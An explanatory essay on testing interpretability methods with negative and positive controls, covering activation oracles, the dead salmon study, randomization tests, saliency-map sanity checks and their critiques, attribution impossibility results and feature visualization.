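# Testing whether an explanation method will explain anything it is asked to

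## Why an explanation method needs cases where there is nothing to explain

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes and why it produces its outputs. Explanation methods take a model and a question about it and return an account of what the model does or why. The account may be a heat map over a photograph, a direction in the network's internal numbers labeled with a concept, a diagram of the parts that carry out a task, or a paragraph of English. Many of these methods return an account for every question, even about things that are not there, so a reader cannot tell from the account alone whether it depends on the model at all.

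Activation oracles are a simple example. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. *Activation Oracles* tells users to choose an activation and "ask any question you like".

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a team in the MATS research programme gave a model arithmetic problems and asked an activation oracle, from the model's activations alone, what number the model was about to produce. The oracle replied "the number 10" for problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. The right number may have ranked lower among the oracle's likely replies, but the team did not check this rigorously. In another experiment, the model worked on puzzles, some of which left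 out a key fact. The oracle reported missing information in 78% of the cases where a fact was missing and in 59% of the cases where nothing was.

The oracle can be useful. Its makers report that it beat every rival method on two of three tests of extracting a secret from a model. The conference version of the MATS study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that it could detect a slight artificial change to a model's activations before the change showed in the model's text. But its empty answers are worded as confidently as its good ones.

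A method's target is what it is supposed to explain. In the arithmetic test, the target was the upcoming number. For a heat map it might be the class "dog", and for other methods it might be a concept, a neuron or an algorithm.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Wrong answers that sound right do more damage than ones like "the number 10", which nobody is likely to rely on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Most later work uses this distinction. They argued that human judges can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

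An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight was random.

Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly. Their measures rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. A negative control avoids part of this problem. The tester builds a case where the thing asked about is absent, and so knows the right answer in advance. If the method reports that thing anyway, the report is unfaithful, however well it reads.

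One such failure should not rule out a method. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation is an approximation, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They wanted faithfulness judged by degree rather than as pass or fail, which means asking how often a method fails.

### What a positive report is worth

Medicine has standard terms for this. Sensitivity is how reliably a test finds what is there. Specificity is how reliably it reports nothing when there is nothing to find, or one minus the false-positive rate. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula that turns these into the figure a user actually wants, the chance that a positive report is true:

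chance that the target is present, given a positive report = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

The prior is the probability that the target is present, before anyone runs the test. If the target is present in 100 of 200 questions, the prior is 50%. A method that reports "found" for 95% of the present targets and 90% of the absent ones gives 95 true positives and 90 false ones. About 51% of its positive reports are correct, so the user learns almost nothing from one. If the false-positive rate fell to 5% and the method still found 95% of the present targets, there would be 95 true positives and 5 false ones, and a positive report would raise the probability from 50% to 95%.

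The ratio of the two rates determines how much a result should change a prior belief. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, which treats a whole research method as a diagnostic machine, calls this the likelihood ratio. It is about 1.06 for the poor method and 19 for the good one. For the activation oracle and its missing facts, it is 78 divided by 59, or 1.3, which raises a 50% prior to about 57%.

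Real tests can be this weak. Monaghan and colleagues describe a blood-test measure for prostate cancer with 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity. Of the men in the study, 23% had clinically significant cancer, compared with 26% of those who tested positive. The negative results were more useful, since 96% of the men who tested negative did not have clinically significant cancer, compared with 77% of the whole group. An explanation method that never returns a negative result cannot provide this kind of information.

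Positive reports are less reliable when targets are rare. If only one target in a hundred is present, just 16% of the positive reports from the good method above, with its 5% false positive rate, are correct. Targets are probably this rare for anyone who searches a large network for something interesting.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They divided the scan into voxels, small blocks of volume, and tested each one separately for a stronger signal during the photographs than during rest. The threshold was p < 0.001, which noise alone should pass about once in a thousand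 tests.

Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

With 8,064 tests at that threshold, noise alone should produce about eight positives, and if the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be above 99.9%. The voxels were not independent, because the standard processing smooths each one into its neighbours. The noisiest voxels also sat close together, so false positives can come in clumps that look like a responding brain region. Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections, one that limits the chance of any false positive across the whole search and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Neither left any active voxels, even at a lenient setting of 0.25.

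Every major software package already included the corrections. In the 2010 journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 brain-scan studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used them, and that 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how the field thinks about such corrections.

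*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system with no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. The AI cases can be harder to correct than the original salmon result. Correcting for the number of tests removes flukes, but some results on random networks are not flukes. A network with random weights still preserves much of the structure in its input, so a method can detect a concept there well above chance, as classifiers do when trained on the activations of a BERT language model with random weights. Such results need to be compared with a better baseline than chance.

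### Four things to remove

A negative control removes one thing and keeps the rest. A tester can remove the model, the labels, the target or the evidence, and that choice determines what the control tests.

The tester removes everything the network learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones, while keeping the architecture and the inputs the same. If the explanation looks the same afterwards, it came from the input, the architecture or the method. Milder versions of the test randomize a single block of layers or use a checkpoint from partway through training.

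Shuffling the labels keeps the same inputs and labels but breaks the pairing between them. Many explanation methods learn a concept from labelled examples. If such a method still "finds" the concept after shuffling, it has enough freedom to fit noise. The tester can also train the model under study on shuffled labels, which produces a trained network that had no real relationship between inputs and labels to learn.

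An explanation method can be tested without altering the model by asking it for information unrelated to the model's current task. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models with a hidden secret word. As a control, the oracle has to recover the word from activations that the model produced while answering questions such as "What is 15 times 27?" A high success rate would suggest lucky prior guesses or fabrication, so the rate on these prompts serves as a baseline for the others. The control assumes that the model's activations do not encode the secret word while it answers unrelated questions.

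Withholding the evidence means asking the question without the activations, or without the input, so the explainer can rely only on what it learned in training. The MATS team tried this on Chinese models that give false answers on censored political topics, and the oracle did at least as well without the activations as with them. Its developers had built it from a model of the same family, so it had already learned the censored facts.

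Whichever control a tester picks has to go through the entire analysis. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) emphasizes this for the selection steps in particular. If a researcher examines fifty neurons and publishes the most striking, the fair comparison is the most striking of fifty neurons in a random network. The paper also shows how a control changes the value of a high score as evidence. Suppose a method picks the right concept out of 100 options 90% of the time. If the control is right 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90. If the control is right half the time, the list of 100 was in effect a list of two, and the ratio is 1.8.

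### Why a positive control is also needed

A method that always returned "nothing here" would pass every negative control, so a test also needs positive controls, cases where the tester knows the thing is present. In *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) illustrate both kinds with a laboratory search for compounds that stop bacteria from growing biofilm, a protective layer. The negative control wells get no compound, so biofilm should grow there. If it does not, every compound will look effective. The positive control wells get an antibiotic known to stop biofilm completely. If biofilm still grows in them, the experiment could not have detected a good compound.

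*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies both checks to simplified models of physical systems. A common requirement is that a simplified model predict its own future. A model that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It always failed a second requirement, that the model preserve chosen measurements of the original system. On test systems with known answers, the two requirements together rejected all 72 null candidates and accepted all 24 genuine ones. The 24 acceptances show that the null candidates were not rejected simply because no model could pass.

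Good positive controls are hard to build. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) audited skin-cancer classifiers using an image generator with seven adjustable settings, one for each feature on a dermatologist's checklist. Raising a setting and measuring the change in the classifier's score should show whether the classifier responds to that feature. As positive controls, they trained classifiers to detect one feature each. The control for a blue-whitish veil failed because the audit pointed to blood vessels and pigmentation.

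The control was largely at fault. Almost no image showed a veil, so the images with the highest and lowest veil scores differed far more in their blood vessels than in their veils, and the classifier had learned to tell them apart mainly by the vessels. A rival method passed this control, but only because it took its examples of veil from the same skewed labels. Rahman and colleagues then paired images that differed in one feature and were nearly equal in the other six. All 16 new controls, covering four features with more dependable knobs, passed.

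Their negative control was also misleading at first. A classifier trained on shuffled melanoma labels responded about 2% as strongly as those trained on the real labels, so the method seemed to pass. But this classifier's output barely varied on any image, and after rescaling the figure was 47%. So they trained 17 more on shuffled labels, and some of these also produced statistically significant responses. A single null model cannot show how large a result chance can produce.

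### The randomization test

A randomization test does this systematically, by comparing the real result with the results the same method gives on many null models, which are versions of the system with the relevant structure destroyed and the rest kept. It is also useful for methods that have no way of reporting "nothing found" (whether they ought to have one is disputed), because it supplies a cut-off from outside. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets it out for explanation methods in general:

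1. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits. For a heat map, this could be how closely its values track what happens when someone alters those parts of the input.
2. Run the method on the real model and record the score.
3. Build B null models, for example by drawing new random weights B times.
4. Run the whole method afresh on each null model and record those scores.
5. Count the null scores that are at least as large as the real one, and compute p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

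The 1 in the formula stands for the real model. If the real model is no different from the null models, its score comes from the same distribution as theirs and is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks highest is therefore 1/(B + 1).

Fisher described permutation tests, which shuffle the labels, in 1935. Yet *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) found that genetics software often left out the 1 that should be added to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would then get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no later correction can remove a zero. With only 20 null models (B = 20) and a threshold of 0.05, leaving out the 1 raises the actual false-positive rate to 2/21, or 9.5%.

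The formula also limits how small p can be. With 20 null models, the minimum is 1/21, about 0.048, even if the real model beats all of them by a wide margin. With 100, it is 1/101, about 0.0099. The 18 shuffled-label classifiers of Rahman and colleagues would give a minimum of 1/19, about 0.053, so this test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold with them. A researcher who tests twelve layers of a network and divides the 0.05 threshold by twelve needs at least 239 null models. Many kinds of null model need no retraining, so this takes less computation than it might seem to.

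A small p-value rules out only the null model that the tester chose. A method that beats random weights may still fail to beat shuffled labels, or may name the wrong concept. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which deals with models' explanations of their own answers, treats passing a control as necessary but never sufficient. It also treats a failed test as support only for "not established", because the influence being tested may run through a part of the model that the test did not touch.

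## Heat maps of what an image classifier looked at

An image classifier gives a photograph a score for each of its classes, such as "Siberian husky" or "espresso". Classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually score 1,000 classes. A saliency map is a heat map over the photograph that marks the pixels with the most influence on one of those scores. People use these maps to debug classifiers, for instance to check that a classifier detects a disease from the patient's lungs and not from text in the corner of the X-ray.

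### A map for any class

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a simple version, which uses the gradient of the score:

1. Choose a photograph and a class c.
2. Run the classifier and read off S_c, its score for that class.
3. For each pixel, compute the derivative of S_c with respect to the pixel's value. This is how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels.
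4. Ignore the signs, and give each pixel the largest of the values for its red, green and blue channels.
5. Rescale the results so that they run from dark to bright.

None of these steps requires the class to be in the photograph. The classifier computes a flute score for a photograph of a dog, and that score has a gradient. In a linear classifier, the score for class c is S_c = w_c · I + b_c, where I is the list of pixel values, w_c is a list of weights for the class and b_c is a constant, so the gradient is w_c for every photograph. The flute map would be the same for a photograph of a flute, a dog or a blank wall. In a deep network the gradient varies with the photograph, but there is still one for every class.

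*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that two classes may have maps with very different values, but rescaling the maps to the usual colour scale makes them look equally strong.

Later methods modify the gradient in various ways:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image (the baseline) to the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
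- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, at each ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input). This gives crisp, attractive pictures.
- Grad-CAM works at the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of features. It weights each feature by its average gradient and adds them up, which gives a blurry patch of heat.
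- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed two maps of the same dog photograph, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They looked essentially the same. The flute map is an unrelated-target baseline, meaning the method's output for a class that has nothing to do with the photograph. Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably take it as a good reason to believe the classifier, so Rudin objects to the habit of demonstrating a method only on the correct class.

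The example is a single figure, with no measurement of how similar the maps are. Their similarity also doesn't prove that the flute map is wrong. A gradient map shows which pixels would change the flute score, and in a photograph with one object, those may well be the object's pixels. If so, the map shows where the network is sensitive but gives little information about why it chose "husky".

*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* took photographs that contained objects of several classes, made a guided backpropagation map for each class, and reduced every map to black and white. The maps for different classes agreed on nearly every pixel. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) also found that guided backpropagation gave very similar maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat" on a photograph of both animals. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues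 (2020) proposed scoring any method by comparing its maps for the classes that the network rates highest and lowest. They also found that features closer to the network's input carry less information about the class, which helps explain why Grad-CAM gives poor maps at earlier layers.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network instead of the class to test whether the maps depended on what the network had learned.

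"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" first tested the methods by replacing a classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output down to the input. After each step, the researchers drew a new heat map for the same image and compared it with the original map. They did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

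They compared the maps with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, with the signs kept.
- The same correlation on absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern.
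- The correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which describe the directions of the edges in each map.

The four measures were calibrated by comparing real maps with random noise. Each averaged within 0.005 of zero, so a high score indicated a real resemblance.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. One network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

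Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that a person looking at the pictures would have missed.

For their second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images of digits and clothing with the labels shuffled. The networks memorized the shuffled labels, matching more than 95% of them in training, but did no better than chance on new images. The researchers compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly too, but still marked most of the digit as relevant. In the integrated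 gradients and gradient × input maps, many values changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. An analyst could have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working classifier.

### Why edges survive

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The edges come from the photograph, so they stay the same when the network's weights are randomized. They also tend to look like a sensible explanation because they trace the object's outline.

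Adebayo and colleagues showed how a network can produce edges without learning anything. They took a network with a single 3×3 filter w, which slides over the image, followed by ReLUs whose outputs the network adds up. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), for k and l from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a patch of uniform brightness, the nearby ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge some are on and some are off, and the value changes. This happens even if the filter is random.

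They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but do not prove it. The argument also applies to the plain gradient, which passed their tests on real networks, so it cannot fully explain why guided backpropagation failed. They cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a simpler problem because they produce a noisy copy of the image even if the gradient is random noise. On MNIST, the background has the value zero, so the digit will always stand out.

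### The replies

The dispute started before the full paper came out. A workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random networks gave much the same maps as trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero. Two maps of the same digit therefore share hundreds of zeros. When the maps are compared by absolute value, these zeros push the rank correlation towards 1 whatever the networks compute.

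When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. Multiplying a digit by two different random vectors gives two results with about the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the digit. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They also noted that the raw values of integrated gradients add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. This total shrank towards zero as the network became random, but rescaling the values for the picture hid the change. The full paper addressed these points by reporting results with and without signs.

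Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) later confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They also found that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

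Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit in an MNIST image, and a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can then agree even if the method depends on the network. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses.

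They designed tasks on which the maps of a trained network and a random network should differ. In one, each image combined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the item from the first group. The guided backpropagation map of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while the map of a random network covered both pictures. The plain gradient maps differed in the same way. In another task, digits shared the image with a rectangle or a circle, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network had learned to name.

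Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, and the tasks were artificial, but one clear case is enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the network. On ordinary photographs with one centred object, a user still cannot tell its map for a trained network from its map for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests, but suspect that careful versions are too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

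*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. An occlusion test blurs the regions that a map marks as important and measures the effect on the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation did better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but worse than all three when tested with random weights. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, also beat those three methods on the occlusion test. Several members of the team had invented LRP and so had a stake in the result, but their arguments can be checked separately.

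One of these arguments concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a perfect result. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass with top marks. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration points the same way, since noise scored about zero on all their measures. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to be noisy, so their good results may owe something to noise.

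Their other argument is that randomizing weights from the output down preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, the layers above receive no information about it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark whatever the upper weights are. Large activations also tend to stay influential. If the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, then by their theorem the smaller activations have at most about a 3% chance of overtaking a positive contribution from the larger ones when the next layer's weights are random. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in ResNet-34, a network of this kind, its 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so an accurate map should stay largely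 the same.

These points explain why a good method's map may change only partly. They explain less well why the map of the bone X-ray still looked the same when every layer of the network was random. Binder and colleagues would still use the test to check whether randomization affects a map at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages the maps of about 50 noisy copies of the image before making the comparison, which removes much of the noise that Binder and colleagues worried about. It also randomizes the network's layers starting from the input. Gradient-based methods did worse on it than on the unsmoothed test, and guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38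 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

The "efficient" version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into a histogram and computes the entropy, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the range. The score is

(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights.

A random network should give a less orderly map, so a positive score is good. In this version of the test, guided backpropagation scored higher than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Purely random maps scored lower than they did in the original test, although in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored even lower than the random maps.

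Hedström and colleagues then evaluated the tests themselves by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the new versions scored best in all 16 settings, sometimes by a tiny margin, but the new versions scored only between about 0.53 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. No saliency method was consistently best, and every method's heat maps changed at least somewhat when the weights were random. If any change counts as a pass, as Binder and colleagues' proposal might suggest, the test rules out none of these methods.

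### An impossibility theorem

These experiments left open whether a better method could solve the problem. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer some basic questions about a model. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that uses a formula from game theory to divide credit among features.

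The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear, roughly, if when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The class of models must also be rich enough to include functions that bend freely near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

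For example, models A and B might each take a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A outputs the feature itself, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output climbs from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases, because both outputs go from 0 to 1 overall. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, which it would for A but not for B.

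Any rule that relies on the score must return "yes" with the same probability, p, for models A and B. Its sensitivity is therefore p and its specificity is 1 − p, which add up to 1, the same as for a coin flip that ignores the model. In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that this sum cannot exceed 1 over the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to practical tasks such as finding features that a model should not be using and advising people how to change a decision about them.

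The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on networks that people train. It also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient gives the right answer in the example above, because it is positive for A and negative for B. But in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on images, all the methods they tried scored close to chance. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than the more complex methods.

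*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models may rank two correlated features in opposite orders, so no single ranking can be right for all the models.

### How researchers use the tests now

Researchers who propose new kinds of maps now routinely run the random-weights test on them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomization as a sign that its maps show what the model sees. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because noise would also give low similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among several, but it randomizes only the last three layers of its network, where those criticisms apply most directly. *Scaling Vision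 Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a check that shuffles the photograph's pixels, which removes the evidence without changing the network.

The choice of measure still matters a lot. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes every layer and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' results, but it keeps the rank correlation of absolute values, which noise can also reduce to zero. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much two measures can disagree about the same map, in this case one built into a classifier for medical images. After randomization, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values get a high cosine similarity almost automatically.

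*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, calls both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM, for example, passed both in 2018, but those tests kept the class fixed, so they could not reveal the problem in Rudin's husky photograph. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared a method's maps for the two classes a network rated highest for an image, using the most important 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. They tested five methods, all Grad-CAM or its relatives, and most failed.

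Some overlap is reasonable, since the top two classes may be a terrier and a poodle with much the same fur. But 50% is a generous limit, because two random selections of 5% of the image would share only about 5% of their pixels.

Williamson and colleagues' method, also named CASE, removes the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with. An earlier repair, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), took a similar approach by making the classes compete for each pixel. CASE gave more distinct maps than other methods and did about as well on a test of faithfulness. In principle, it could return an almost empty map when nothing distinguishes a class from those it is confused with. Williamson and colleagues looked for such cases among 4,774 maps and found none.

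## Images generated to show what a neuron or direction responds to

A heat map explains a network's response to one photograph. To find out what one part of a network responds to in general, researchers can generate an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. They call this method activation maximization and the resulting images feature visualizations.

### An image for any target

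The target can be a class score, a single neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. Papers often use "unit" for either a neuron or a channel. The target can also be a direction in activation space. If a layer has 256 units, its activation φ(x) for an image x is a list of 256 numbers. A direction v is another list of 256 numbers, and the response along it is φ(x) · v, found by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. For a single unit, v has a 1 in that unit's place and zeros everywhere else.

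*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes the version that most of the studies below tested:

1. Choose a target and a formula for its response, f(x).
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the pixels, and change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises f.
4. Repeat many times, using a regularizer (a rule that favours natural-looking images) to suppress noise.

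Step 3 works for any direction, including one chosen at random. The procedure doesn't check whether the network uses that direction.

Images generated without a regularizer usually consist of fine-grained patterns that strongly activate the target but that a person cannot interpret. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, attributes this to the huge number of images that strongly activate any given neuron, most of which are unrecognizable. The patterns resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses activation maximization to make both visualizations and adversarial examples.

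*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests unconstrained optimization starting from an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class. The optimizer still got six networks to output the target class in 93% to 100% of cases. One constrained version succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on each of the six, so an optimizer can be built that almost always fails from this starting point.

Regularizers vary in strength. A weak one penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifts and rotates the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survive. A strong one uses a generative model trained on real images. This gives the most realistic images, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the regularizer. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a fairly strong regularizer. It optimizes a text prompt from which Stable Diffusion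 generates an image, and that image will tend to look realistic whatever the neuron responds to.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, show how much can depend on these choices. They visualized raw channels inside Stable Diffusion itself, as well as features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. They started from an image that Stable Diffusion had generated while they amplified the target channel or feature. This produced trees, feathers and flowers, whereas starting from noise produced only noise for every target they tested.

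At one setting, a channel's starting image contained a house-like pattern, so the channel could have been mistaken for a house detector. But the same pattern appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed, which showed that it had nothing to do with the channel.

The image generated for another feature was a muddy texture until Szokalski and Modrzejewski strengthened the regularizers, after which it showed cables. They think the stronger regularizers helped the optimizer find what the feature represents, and cables also appear in the dataset images that activate it. But they chose the settings that produced the best-looking images, so some of the clarity comes from that choice. A fair control would tune the settings for random directions too.

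### Random directions and rotated units

The random-direction control is older than most of these methods. In 2013, researchers often explained a unit by looking at the natural images that activated it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for both units and random directions in the same layer, using images the networks had not seen in training. On handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Random directions in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, also gave rows of images that seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units.

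They judged this by eye, from rows of examples. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar control on text, in which annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single coordinates of a model's activations and in 82% of the sets for random directions. They found one in only 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random, so the top sentences for a random direction really did have something in common, partly because similar sentences lie close together in activation space. But the likelihood ratio was 80 to 82, or about 1, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a direction was special.

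Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, challenged Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion by counting. They put together a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They then scored each unit against almost 1,200 concepts:

1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
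2. In each image, mark the region where the unit exceeds that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the marked regions and the labelled regions overlap by the total area that either covers.
4. If the best score is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector. Bau and colleagues computed this score for the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. Then they multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix Q, which replaced the units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. Rotation loses no information, since the rest of the network can undo it and classify every image exactly as before. The score fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if most directions stood for concepts. Partial rotations produced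 smaller drops.

The two findings are compatible because Szegedy and colleagues accepted any resemblance among a handful of top images, while Bau and colleagues required a match with a labelled concept across the whole dataset. A direction that responds to a kind of curve with no label would seem meaningful in the first test but would not count in the second. The second test's threshold was also low, at 4% overlap, although Bau and colleagues report that changing it did not affect how the networks ranked. *Feature Visualization* partly supports both findings, reporting that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single units do.

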